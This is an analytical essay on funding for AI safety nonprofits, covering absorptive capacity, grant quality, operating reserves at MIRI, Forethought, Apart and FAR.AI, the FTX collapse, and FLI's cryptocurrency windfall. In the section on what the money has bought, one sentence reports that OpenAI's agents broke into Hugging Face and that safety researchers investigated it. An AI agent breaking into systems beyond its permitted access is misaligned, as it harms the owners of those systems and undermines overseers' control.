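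Tuna's clearest regret about moving too slowly concerns lead poisoning. Coefficient Giving identified it as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but waited for more data and research, and she pointed out that the children exposed in those years can't get them back. She thinks uncertainty doesn't have to prevent action. The example only partly applies to AI safety, because delaying work on lead exposure does fairly predictable harm, while the harm from delaying an alignment grant depends on when AI arrives and whether the research would have worked.

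### How much more money the field could use

Some months before Anthropic's listing, one estimate put AI safety nonprofits' spending at about $1 billion a year and the money potentially available to them at nearly $100 billion, mostly from Anthropic's shareholders. Someone else the estimator considered reasonable put the available amount at $40 billion. The estimator thought the best remaining opportunities were already several times worse than the average, because donors had funded the most promising first. If yearly spending doubled, the next dollar would do about half as much good as it did then. The estimator expected spending to reach roughly $2 billion a year by the time Anthropic's shareholders could sell.

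In the payout formulas, that is η = 1. Suppose "several times worse" means three times worse, and set the good done by the first billion at 1. The second billion then adds 0.23, and going from $2 billion to $10 billion a year adds another 0.54. Ten times the money would therefore do about 77% more good. Returns decline steeply, but the extra spending is still worthwhile if the money would otherwise sit in an account until it is useless.

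These figures are one person's judgment, and they assume the extra money arrives suddenly. With two years' notice, the field could train supervisors and start organizations, so its returns would fall more slowly. Estimates of current spending are also rough. In a talk, Manifund's head, Austin Chen, put yearly safety spending at $100 million to $500 million (Manifund, 2025), a gap that a single large funder's growth could account for.

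If the field can spend $1 billion in 2026 and double its spending every year, it will have spent $15 billion by the end of 2029, or 15% of $100 billion. If spending grows by 50% a year instead, the total will be only about $8 billion. Both totals fall short of the 30% to 50% that Manifund recommended to a large donor in its reply to MacAskill. A single donor can reach that target if others hold back, but donors as a group can reach it only if the field more than doubles each year or they find something to fund other than today's kind of organization. Much of the new wealth would therefore remain unspent in 2030 even if nobody deliberately saved it.

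Spending more later can't make up for lost time. Manifund made this point about new organizations, and it also applies to people and politics. A student choosing a career in 2026 can become a useful researcher by 2029, but a program that first reaches students in 2029 is too late to produce researchers that year. A candidate's position on AI in 2028 may depend on what advocates did in 2026. The argument is strongest for credibility, because almost nothing can substitute for it. It is weaker for technical research, because a scientist who already works at an AI company can switch to safety in weeks if the offer is good enough.

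### Proposals for spending billions

An essay from the blog The Counterfactual accepts that research can't absorb billions of dollars, since only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It suggests spending the money on mass media and politics instead, because those industries are already set up to use it. A presidential campaign or a blockbuster film costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most Americans say they favor AI safety rules, but in one 2026 poll voters ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues. The spending would aim to turn that mild support into pressure on legislators.

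Being able to spend more money doesn't mean the field can spend it well. *The AI Doc*, the field's biggest film so far, had an Oscar-winning director and took $713,480 at the American box office, or roughly 64,000 tickets by the author's estimate. The author blames the cinema release and would use streaming services next time. That may be right, but the film is a warning that an expensive product can miss its audience. Lobbying also costs less than the essay's phrase "billions into political infrastructure" implies. The author puts federal lobbying in 2025 at $310,000 for the CAIS Action Fund, a safety advocacy group, and $105 million for the whole AI industry, so a donor could match the industry without spending billions.

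Too much money might even do harm. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that political money spent too narrowly and visibly provokes opponents and can ruin an issue. He says high-profile spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, most of which think alike, so new donors would either overfund those few or give nothing. His remedy is to build a wider range of organizations before the money arrives, which also requires someone to spend early, but on different things.

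The Counterfactual also proposes paying for more grantmakers, since the field has only 30 to 60, and hiring senior researchers away from AI companies, where most earn $500,000 to $1 million a year. Although the aim is to spend billions quickly, whatever money remains would go into prizes and an endowment to keep the field running.

### Quality, pay and dependence on one funder

Funders that decide faster presumably make more bad grants. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants a year, 10 of them useless, and that shorter investigations would let it make 200, 40 of them useless. It would then make 160 good grants instead of 90, but four times as many useless ones. A funder with more money than it can place should accept this if a failed grant costs only money. It should be more careful where a bad group would also tie up scarce researchers or damage the field's reputation.

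Evaluators already have very little time. The Counterfactual reports that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three investigators in 2025, when by Berger's count it made over 200 grants. That is more than one grant a week for each investigator, in addition to the proposals they reviewed and turned down. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker there, wrote that when his team's headcount tripled, its number of grants roughly tripled too, and the team thought the spread of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If he is right, grantmaking was limited by a shortage of evaluators rather than of good projects, and hiring eased that shortage without lowering quality. But the team was judging its own grants, before most of the funded work was finished.

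New donors will have a harder time than Hazell's team. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, warns that applicants have a strong incentive to oversell themselves and that most philanthropists who try to give away many millions fall for grifters or drift into bureaucratic conformity. His new platform, Lightcone Commons, lets donors share evaluators, who get 2% of the money they direct. Sharing saves scarce evaluators' time, though the percentage fee may tempt them to recommend larger grants.

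Higher pay expands the field only if it brings in new people. If the salaries of 100 safety researchers rise from $300,000 to $600,000 and nobody new joins, donors pay an extra $30 million a year for the same research. If the raise attracts 50 more researchers from AI companies, each one costs donors $1.2 million a year, counting the raises for everyone else. That might be a reasonable price on short timelines, when there is no time to train replacements, but higher pay also makes it harder for small groups without large grants to keep their staff. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan for higher salaries, and it has considered raising its own because some candidates could earn millions at AI companies.

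A dominant funder's preferences also shape what people study. *Passive* grantmaking, which *What's wrong with grantmaking* defines as evaluating proposals, leaves most of the ideas to applicants. Coefficient Giving now also looks for founders. Its call for new organizations, Project Tailwind, lists problems it wants someone to work on and offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. This should produce more organizations than waiting for applications would, but more of them will reflect one funder's view of the problem. One critic counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams, and suspected that this led the teams to favor research. Berger shares some of this concern in his letter, where he says he doesn't want Coefficient Giving to treat grantees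 almost like subcontractors who fill slots in its own plan.

Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, so about four-fifths of its money still came from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A group that has tripled its staff on such a grant can't easily replace the funding if the couple's priorities or fortune change. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter quoted an AI model's answer of 10% and would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were also heavily exposed to AI. Forbes India estimated that Moskovitz and Tuna's direct stake in Anthropic was worth only about $500 million in late 2025, but a crash could also reduce the rest of their fortune. Another commenter made the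 mission hedging argument that safety money would be worth less after such a crash. That may reassure donors, but the groups they encouraged to hire would still have salaries to pay.

### What the money has bought so far

There are very few measurements of what a dollar of AI safety funding achieves, and hardly any at the scale of 2026. The most visible result is from Redwood. Coefficient Giving gave it $36.6 million in November 2025, and the following summer Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Few people outside the AI companies could have done that, and Redwood's staff could because donors had supported them for years. But one good investigation isn't enough to tell whether Redwood would have succeeded with half the money, or what the $70 million that followed will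 add.

Other indicators measure inputs rather than results. MATS counts alumni who found jobs in the field. Coefficient Giving counts dollars as a proxy for good opportunities found, though it acknowledges that moving money isn't the goal. A better test would be to compare similar groups that received different amounts, or to have outsiders grade finished projects without knowing their cost. Until someone does this, the claim that quality has held up during a sixfold increase in commitments is supported mainly by the funders' own statements.

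Tsimerman's institute will give an early indication of whether more funding can bring more people into AI safety. It hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. If it meets those targets, it will show that a new organization can recruit quickly from outside the field. It will take longer to learn whether the mathematicians' work makes AI systems safer, and Coefficient Giving will probably have to decide on the institute's next grant before it knows.

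## Operating reserves and runway at alignment nonprofits

A nonprofit that hires quickly after a large grant needs to know how long it can pay its new staff. Dividing its total assets by its yearly spending usually overstates that time.

Suppose a group spends $4 million a year and counts $6 million in assets. It has $3 million in unrestricted cash, $1 million that a donor restricted to a new project, $1 million that another donor has promised in an email, and $1 million of computers and office equipment. Dividing $6 million by $4 million gives 18 months. But the group can't pay its existing staff with the restricted money, the second donor can still back out, and used computers sell for much less than they cost. Only the $3 million in cash counts, so the runway is nine months. (If the restricted grant paid for a year of work already in the $4 million budget, the cash would have to cover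 only $3 million and would last a year.)

The group also needs money to close properly. It will owe staff their notice pay and perhaps severance, and it may have years left on a lease. If closing costs $500,000, the board has $2.5 million to operate on, which lasts 7.5 months. Growth shortens this further. Let R be the usable reserve, s the current rate of spending per year and g the continuous growth rate of spending. The money then lasts

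T = ln(1 + gR/s)/g

years. If spending is growing by 50% a year, g is about 0.405 and the $2.5 million lasts 6.7 months.

A signed grant adds to an organization's reserves only when the cash arrives. Coefficient Giving granted Epoch AI $68 million over three years, but Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $22.7 million for October 2026. That is about a third of the total, so it looks like the first of three yearly payments. An organization can reasonably plan on later payments, but it can't use them to cover a shortfall before they arrive.

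### How many months to hold

American nonprofits are usually advised to hold three to six months of operating costs in reserve. That suits a charity with thousands of small donors, because they rarely all stop giving at once. AI safety research groups often depend on two or three funders who pay in large, irregular amounts. Epoch's April 2025 grant from Coefficient Giving was $8.5 million, and the next of comparable size came eighteen months later.

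The reserves a group needs also depend on how long funders take to decide. If its main funder takes six months to refuse and the next one takes six months to agree, the group needs a year of expenses to survive one rejection, plus the cost of closing in case the second funder refuses too. Specialized staff are another reason to hold more than the usual amount, because they are harder to replace than, say, a receptionist. A research group that lays off a team that took three years to form may never get it back.

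The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced AI, such as conflict between AI systems, aims to hold 12 months of operating reserves (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). In late 2025 it was seeking $400,000 to expand in 2026 and keep to that target.

### MIRI's two years

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to do mainly technical alignment research and now mostly warns the public and policymakers about superintelligence. It aims to keep at least two years of operating expenses in reserve because this makes it easier to hire people, start long projects and keep fundraising from crowding out other work (MIRI, 2025). It expected to have $10 million at the end of 2025 and to spend about $8 million in 2026, a runway of 15 months.

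In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million to raise its reserve from $10 million to $16 million, enough for two years at its median projected budget of $8 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered $1.6 million of this on condition that other donors gave as much. The median budget included $0.6 million to $1 million for new staff. Without them, the existing reserve would have lasted 16 or 17 months. With faster growth, the budget could pass $10 million, and the existing reserve would last less than a year.

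MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million including matching funds, or 57% of its goal, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). It was still the most successful fundraiser in MIRI's history, and it extended the organization's runway to about 20 months. Donors gave about $515,000 before December 25 and another $1.29 million by the end of the month, including $582,000 on the last day. A director who set the next year's budget on December 24 would have greatly underestimated the total.

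In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete MIRI's fundraising goal, and soon afterward Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together, these gifts were almost four times the $3.4 million the fundraiser had already brought in. Adding all of this to the expected $10 million in reserves gives $26.3 million, which would last 39 months, until spring 2029, at $8 million a year, or until late summer 2028 at $10 million a year. MIRI says its reserves roughly tripled, which is slightly more than these figures imply. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money and no longer had to, but another group couldn't sensibly plan on two such gifts arriving in time.

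### What the reserve did for six years

Between 2019 and 2025, MIRI funded its work mostly from large gifts received in 2020 and 2021 and from its savings. Its annual spending ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. It spent roughly $37 million to $41 million in total from 2020 through 2025.

During those years MIRI scaled back its old research, reconsidered its strategy, and hired new communications and governance teams. It didn't know whether the people who had funded its alignment research would also pay for the new work (MIRI 2024). With only six months of reserves, it would have had to persuade them before it had anything to show. Its larger reserve let it build the teams and write a book first.

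The same freedom meant that MIRI didn't have to convince donors each year that its work was still worth funding. Whether this was good for the field depends on how well MIRI judged its own work. The long break from fundraising also left it unsure who its supporters were. In the 2025 fundraiser, 155 returning donors gave 62% of the individual donations and 195 new donors gave the rest. MIRI couldn't have predicted this, and its first goal was too high.

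MIRI had most of its reserve in American and foreign stocks and bonds. In 2024, a good market and lower spending than planned left it with a projected $16 million, enough for just over two years, and it called off that year's fundraiser. But if $12 million of the reserve had been in stocks and they had fallen by 30%, MIRI would have lost $3.6 million, or half a year of its 2025 spending, probably when its donors were also poorer. It seems safer to keep the next year's costs in cash or short-term government bonds and invest only the rest.

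### Groups with less to spare

Forethought, which studies how to handle a very fast transition to advanced AI, had a much shorter runway. In late 2025, it had enough money to cover its baseline budget until mid-December 2026, about a year away, according to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). The baseline budget for 2026 was $4.1 million, for the equivalent of about 13 full-time staff. An expanded budget of $5.1 million would have supported about 16, but spending at that rate from January would have used up the existing money by early October. Forethought asked for $2.4 million to extend the baseline budget to June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well. It doesn't seem to have published how much it raised. It was still releasing new work in the summer of 2026, but the money it already had would have covered that.

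Apart Research (2025), which runs weekend research contests and trains people who do well in them, appealed publicly for funding only weeks before its money ran out in June 2025. It asked for $954,800 to pay eight full-time staff and run its programs for a year. Half of that would have lasted until the end of 2025, and $238,700 would have lasted three months. With $120,000, it would have had to cut staff and all its programs. The full request was 40% more than the roughly $680,000 it had raised in the previous twelve months.

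Apart's leaders were confident that the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker, would renew its support, because Apart had done better than its last grant required. But the fund was short of money. Apart had also expanded on the assumption that its income would keep rising as it had since 2022. It could get restricted grants for particular research projects fairly easily, but only three funders regularly paid for the organization as a whole. An income statement that combined both kinds of grants would have made Apart look more financially secure than it was.

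Apart Research survived, and its chief executive became chairman and served as interim head while the board looked for a successor. By November 2025, Apart had about four full-time staff, half the number in the appeal, and said it was working at capacity. It had still run five contests since June, including its largest ever, with over 1,000 participants. The shortage seems to have hurt individual training more than large events, which cost little per participant.

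FAR.AI, a technical safety group, was in a better position. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced in January that five main funders and others had committed over $30 million during 2025. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. If each researcher costs roughly $1 million a year, $30 million would last a team of 15 two years. If the team grows steadily to 30 during the first year and stays there, the money would last 15 months. Some of the commitments may be restricted or due over several years, so FAR.AI's actual runway could be quite different.

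| Organization | Date | Money and plans | Runway | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | End of 2024, projected | $16 million in reserve | Just over 2 years | Called off a planned fundraiser |
| MIRI | End of 2025, projected | $10 million, with a budget of $8 million | 15 months | About 39 months after gifts in early 2026 |
| Forethought | Late 2025 | Baseline budget of $4.1 million | About 1 year | No total published |
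| Apart Research | Mid-2025 | Asked for $954,800 for a year | A few weeks | About four full-time staff by November 2025 |
| FAR.AI | January 2026 | Over $30 million in commitments | Unclear | Planned to double its research team in 2026 |

### When a funder collapses

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, much of it to people working on AI safety and other long-term risks. Its staff resigned on November 10, 2022, as FTX was failing, and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had committed to (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). A group that followed the usual advice to count only signed commitments would still have counted these grants.

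FTX's bankruptcy estate also sought the return of past donations, because the money might have belonged to customers. Its lawyers listed over 1,200 donations. They recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to the court-appointed examiner, as quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*. They decided the smallest donations weren't worth pursuing, although some people who had received less than $50,000 also got letters.

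Suppose a group spends $4 million a year and has $3 million in the bank and a signed commitment of $2 million from FTX. Counting the commitment, its runway is 15 months. When FTX fails, the runway drops to nine months. If the group then sets aside $1.5 million in case it has to repay an FTX grant it spent the year before, it has four and a half months left. It must find new funding in that time, while other FTX grantees are asking the same few funders for help.

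BERI, a charity that supports university researchers working on existential risk, returned all its FTX money in a settlement. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, pointed out in *Habryka's Quick takes* that the American branch of Effective Ventures had asked a court to approve repayment of all $22.5 million it received in 2022. He guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. Effective Ventures said that it had already secured the money and that none of its projects would have to contribute. A small group without such a backer would have had to pay from its own reserve.

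FTX demanded $5 million from Lightcone, which it claimed had helped to buy a former hotel in Berkeley for conferences, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*. Lightcone disputed the figure and said it had received about $4 million, nearly all of which it had spent on the intended programs before FTX collapsed. It offered a large part of its remaining assets and cash to settle, but the estate refused. A building is a poor reserve in a dispute like this because its owner can't sell part of it to pay legal fees.

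FTX was an extreme case, but donors can lose wealth at the same time without any fraud. MIRI noted that cryptocurrency prices were down in late 2025, which may have reduced gifts from people who had given generously in boom years. A nonprofit can test its exposure to such losses by recalculating its runway without its largest funder, or without any of the donors whose wealth depends on AI shares.

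### What an idle reserve costs

People who expect transformative AI soon can reasonably ask why an alignment nonprofit should keep two years of salaries in reserve. If money is useless after transformative AI arrives, the case for a reserve depends on the damage it prevents before then.

Suppose the group with a $4 million budget is deciding whether to hold an extra year of costs in reserve. The $4 million earns 5% a year, but the value of spending it falls each year by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate, λ. With a discount rate of 1%, the yearly cost of waiting is (λ − 4%) of the money. Suppose also that if the group closed, donors would have to spend $6 million to rebuild the team. The table shows how much the extra reserve must reduce the yearly chance of closure to be worth holding.

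| Median wait for transformative AI | Yearly cost of holding $4 million | Necessary cut in the yearly chance of closure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $1.2 million | 20 percentage points |
| 4 years | $530,000 | 9 points |
| 12 years | $70,000 | 1 point |
| 24 years | None | None |

With a four-year median timeline, a reserve is worth holding if it cuts the yearly chance of closure from 12% to 3%. A cut that large is plausible for a group with one funder and three months of cash, but much less so for a group that already has five funders and a year of costs saved. The first year of reserves is therefore far easier to justify than the second. The $6 million figure is a guess, and a reserve in safe assets would probably earn less than 5%, which weakens the case for holding one. However, a group that sees AI coming can spend its reserve quickly at the end, as long as it can find people or compute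 to spend it on.

Some work also produces results sooner than funders used to expect, which makes it worse to leave the money idle. Kairos (2026), which runs training programs for people entering AI safety, used to think its most promising participants took one to three years to have an impact, but now estimates five to nine months. Kairos is judging its own program, and only its strongest participants, but if the estimate is roughly right, $1 million spent on training this winter could bring useful people into the field before the end of 2027.

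A reserve can also displace gifts to other groups. Moskovitz's $10 million for MIRI was more than ten times what Apart had asked for in 2025. If he would otherwise have given the money to groups that were about to lay people off, MIRI's third year of runway was funded with money that could have saved those jobs. But his fortune has been growing faster than he gives it away, so he might well have kept the $10 million, in which case giving it to MIRI took little from the rest of the field. The displacement argument is stronger for a donor who has already fixed how much to give this year.

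The reserve a nonprofit needs to protect its independence is harder to estimate. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for evaluating their models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR competes with those companies for staff and that fundraising partly limits its hiring. METR accepts gifts from employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and keeps these gifts below half of its funding. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. If it raised $15 million in total, less than $7.5 million could come from AI company employees. A group with rules like these has fewer donors to turn to in an emergency, so it needs a reserve that lasts longer than that of a group that takes money from anyone, with enough cash to let it publish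 findings a donor dislikes.

Several groups could protect themselves with less money by sharing a reserve. Suppose ten groups each spend $4 million a year, and each has a 10% chance of losing its funding this year. If each holds an extra year of costs, they keep $40 million unspent in total. A shared fund of $12 million could cover three groups for a year, and the chance that more than three lose their funding is 1.3% if the losses are independent. They would not be independent in an event like the FTX collapse, when many groups would need the fund at once. A shared fund would therefore work best for ordinary problems, such as a late grant decision or a rejected renewal, with each group keeping a smaller reserve of its own for a general crash.

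### How funders shape reserves

A group's reserve depends partly on how long its grants last. With a one-year grant and a six-month wait for renewal, a director has to reapply halfway through, before much of the work is finished. A two-year grant allows eighteen months before reapplying and makes it easier to hire. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. It grew from three people in January 2026 to twelve, and aimed for eighteen by the end of the year.

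When that grant ends, Kairos will need about $25 million a year to keep spending at the same average rate. Redwood's two-year grant of more than $70 million, also from Coefficient Giving, will probably run out around the same time, in 2028. If the funder has less money or has changed its mind about timelines, several of the field's larger groups could need new support within months of each other. Coefficient Giving could reduce this risk by renewing each grant a year before it ends, so that every group has at least a year of committed funding.

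Funders can discourage saving by paying only the gap between a group's budget and the cash it already has. If the group saves $500,000 by renting a cheaper office, its next grant shrinks by $500,000, so the director learns to spend the money before the end of the year. A funder can avoid this by agreeing with the group on a reserve target, perhaps twelve months of costs, and ignoring any savings below it. A ceiling on reserves is also useful. MIRI called off its 2024 appeal when it found that it had two years of reserves, which left other groups with one fewer competitor for donations that winter.

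Conditions on a grant can make planning harder even when they bring in more money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's match gave MIRI's donors a reason to give, but MIRI couldn't count on the full match until donors had given $1.6 million. A funder that expects to cut its support can help by giving early notice. Apart could have cut costs gradually, or started its appeal months sooner, if it had known in 2024 that the Long-Term Future Fund might not have enough money to renew its grant.

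## Sudden windfalls to a single organization

A nonprofit that has always worried about running out of money can suddenly receive more than it knows how to use. In 2020 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, spent $469,000 and reported no salaries, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. The next year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens that InfluenceWatch values at $665.8 million, about 1,400 times its 2020 spending.

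An organization in this position has to decide when to sell the gift, how much to grow, how much to give to other groups and how much to keep. It also has to settle what it owes the donor, preferably before accepting the gift.

### When to sell

Buterin's gift was in SHIB, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. Nobody could have sold that many tokens at the quoted price, because the sales would have pushed the price down. In March 2026 Buterin said he had expected FLI to get only $10 million to $25 million for them, according to a CoinDesk report that MEXC republished. By his account, FLI got roughly $500 million. CryptoRelief, an Indian COVID-19 relief fund that received the other half of his donation, got about as much. FLI's 2021 tax return shows a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales. If all of that loss came from the tokens, they brought in about $542 million, or 81% of their reported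 value.

Selling quickly was probably right, even at a discount. Suppose a small charity owns $100 million in tokens that will either triple or lose 90% of their value within a year, with equal chances. On average they will be worth $155 million. But if η = 1, so that each doubling of the charity's money adds the same benefit, holding the tokens is only as good as having $55 million for certain. The charity should therefore sell now even if that costs it 40% of the quoted price. It can afford more risk if it plans to give the money to a large field in which its gift is a small part of the total. (A charity that receives AI company shares also has to consider mission hedging, which doesn't apply to a joke cryptocurrency.)

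Even after selling the tokens, FLI lost another $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. That was 28% of what it had at the start of the year. Like an operating reserve, a windfall that a charity plans to spend within a few years is safer in short-term government bonds.

### Where the money went

The table shows how FLI's net assets fell from $537 million to less than $12 million during 2022.

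| FLI in 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | $537.1 million |
| Investment income and new gifts | +$4.4 million |
| Investment losses | −$150.8 million |
| Grant to the Lightcone Foundation, a related body | −$162.6 million |
| Grant to the Future of Life Foundation, a related body | −$25.0 million |
| Other grants | −$185.1 million |
| FLI's own programs and management | −$6.3 million |
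| Net assets at the end of the year | $11.6 million |

FLI spent 71% of its starting assets that year, by the figures on its tax return. This overstates how fast it was spending down, because at least half of the grant money went to organizations that FLI had set up. According to Siviq, a database of tax filings, all four directors of the Lightcone Foundation (a different organization from Lightcone Infrastructure) also sat on FLI's five-member board, and the foundation's tax return counted only one of them as independent. The foundation's only grant in 2022 was $10 million to a donor-advised fund that it advises. Most of the $162.6 million therefore stayed under largely the same control.

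The other $185.1 million is harder to trace. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists no recipients that could account for it. FLI's real payout rate in 2022 could have been anywhere from about 1%, if none of that money went to independent charities, to about 36%, if all of it did. InfluenceWatch reports that FLI turned most of Buterin's gift into an endowment. Lightcone's share was too small to be most of the gift, so some of the $185.1 million was probably set aside as well.

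FLI's spending since then is easier to follow.

| Year | FLI's own work | Grants | Money from Lightcone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $6.5 million | $9.9 million | $4.3 million |
| 2024 | $9.9 million | $7.5 million | $21.1 million |
| 2025 | $19.5 million | $26.7 million | $45.2 million |

In 2023 about $6.5 million of the grants went back to Lightcone, which gave FLI $4.3 million in the same year. Only about $3 million went to other recipients. In 2024 nearly all the grants went to outside groups. Siviq lists $1.5 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, and about $620,000 for university research on nuclear war. The largest grant, $2.5 million, went through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to projects that included the AI policy group Encode. The 2025 accounts don't name the recipients,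 but their list of FLI's dealings with related bodies includes no grants.

FLI couldn't have spent the windfall on its own work, which cost about $42 million in total from 2022 through 2025. That is 8% of the $500 million, although the yearly cost tripled over that time. A donor who gives a small group this much money is in practice creating a new grantmaker, and should ask whether its staff are good at choosing grants as well as doing their present work.

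### What counts as the endowment

An earlier version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* said that FLI had covered the gap between its 2024 income and spending "out of our endowment". The current version refers to "funds functioning as an endowment", accountants' term for money that a board has set aside and is free to spend. The term fits Buterin's gift, which FLI describes as unconditional. Yet FLI, on its tax return for 2024, and Lightcone, on its return for 2022, both answered "no" when asked whether they held any endowment, including one set up by the board. A related organization might have held one, or the two organizations might use the word more loosely on their websites than on tax forms.

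Lightcone's 2022 return also classified all of its assets as donor-restricted, but the restriction came from FLI, not Buterin. FLI and Lightcone are both exempt from the public support test because they are legally classified as charities that support other charities. The law sets no minimum payout for Lightcone's version of that status.

The spending figures are a better guide to FLI's plans than the word "endowment". Kindora lists Lightcone's assets as $174.4 million, apparently at the end of 2024, since its year labels run late. A 5% payout from that would be $8.7 million a year. Lightcone spent $34.1 million on grants and other costs in the same year, about 20% of those assets, and in 2025 it gave FLI alone $45.2 million, or 26%. With a 5% real return, Lightcone could keep paying FLI at the 2025 rate until spring 2029. If it also kept giving other recipients about $13 million a year,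 as it did in 2024, the money would run out a year earlier.

That looks much more like a spend-down than a perpetual endowment, and the pace would suit a funder with short timelines. But FLI hasn't announced a closing date, and other related bodies may hold more of Buterin's money. The year of heavy spending could also be an exception. Investment gains or new gifts added about $66 million to Lightcone's assets between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, so the 5% return may also be too low.

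### Independence from the donor

Before Buterin made the gift, FLI had shown him a plan that covered all the major risks, along with efforts to promote peace and better public reasoning. In his March 2026 statement, he said that FLI had since shifted to "focusing on cultural and political action as a primary method", and that he disagreed with this strategy. FLI's accounts offer some support for his description, since its spending on media and outreach roughly tripled from 2024 to 2025, to $5.8 million.

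FLI calls the gift unconditional and says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, both in the earlier version of its finance page and in the one it published after his statement. In the newer version, FLI adds that the gift helps guarantee the independence it needs "to pursue our mission without compromise".

This independence is most clearly useful when a donor's interests conflict with the work. FLI takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build AGI, so it can call for laws that would hurt those companies without losing a grant. A group that raises its whole budget every year from people with AI shares would find that harder, even if none of them ever complained. An endowment also lets an organization change its plans, as MIRI's reserve did. FLI's 2021 plan predates ChatGPT, and a donor with a veto could have held FLI to it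 long after the staff decided something else was more urgent.

But an organization that doesn't need donors can ignore them when they notice real mistakes, as well as when they push for the wrong things. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, Lightcone provided 99% of FLI's revenue in 2025, and everyone else gave about $37,000. FLI did little fundraising, so the small sum doesn't prove that few people support its work, but it does mean that FLI could continue for years without persuading anyone outside its own circle of organizations that its strategy was good. If Buterin, who provided nearly all the money, disagrees with that strategy, he can only complain in public.

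An endowment therefore has both benefits and dangers, and which are greater depends on what replaces the donor's judgment. Directors who don't also run the related bodies could provide some of that judgment, as could outside reviewers with access to unpublished results. An organization could also raise a tenth of its budget from new donors each year. For FLI in 2025 that would have been $4.6 million, enough to show whether informed people still want to pay for the work without giving any of them control over it. These checks are more valuable under short timelines, because a board that takes five years to discover that its strategy doesn't work may have no time left to try another.

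Donors can protect themselves too. Buterin could have paid in five yearly installments and stopped if he disagreed, but then FLI couldn't have planned beyond the next payment, and its staff might have learned to tell him what he wanted to hear. A written agreement would have been less intrusive, and could have stated whether the plan was a promise or only an illustration and how FLI would tell him about a major change.

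The two sides should also have agreed on what would happen if the tokens sold for far more than expected. A donor who thinks he is giving $25 million has less reason to negotiate terms than one who knows he is giving $500 million. They could have decided, for instance, that FLI would have complete freedom over the first $50 million and would consult the donor on a plan for anything above that.

### MacKenzie Scott's gifts and the funding cliff

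Another common worry about windfalls is the funding cliff, where an organization hires people with the new money and nobody else will pay their salaries when it runs out. The best evidence comes from the gifts of MacKenzie Scott. In five years she gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 nonprofits, with no restrictions on how or when they could spend it.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that studies donors, surveyed recipients of MacKenzie Scott's gifts for three years. It approached more than 700 nonprofits for the first survey, and 277 responded (Fortune, 2022). Of these, 73% were hiring staff or consultants, and over 90% were using some of the gift to strengthen their finances. The center sent the second survey to 1,545 nonprofits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fears That Charities Can’t Handle MacKenzie Scott Donations Are Unfounded, Study Finds* (2023).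 Only 11 respondents, fewer than 2%, reported a major challenge from the gift, although more than three-quarters of the funders the center interviewed had worried that nonprofits couldn't handle such sums.

*Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) reports on the final survey, from the summer of 2024. Of the more than 1,900 organizations invited, 813 (43%) responded. Most leaders said they were managing the money to keep their organizations financially sound in the long term, and few expected a funding cliff when it ran out.

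These are mostly leaders' opinions of their own management. The center received $10 million from Scott, though it paid for the study with other donors' money. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues found that larger organizations were slightly less likely to respond, but they could not check whether the same was true of organizations in trouble. If 40% of recipients answered a survey and 2% of them reported serious trouble, while 10% of the rest were in serious trouble, the true share would be about 7%, which is more than three times the reported figure but still low. Trouble would have to be far more common than that among the organizations that didn't respond to reverse the result.

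The researchers also compared recipients' tax filings with those of nonprofits that got nothing from Scott but had similar budgets, fields and sources of income. This is better evidence than opinions, but Scott's team had chosen recipients partly for their stable finances and experienced leaders, so they might have done better than the others even without her money.

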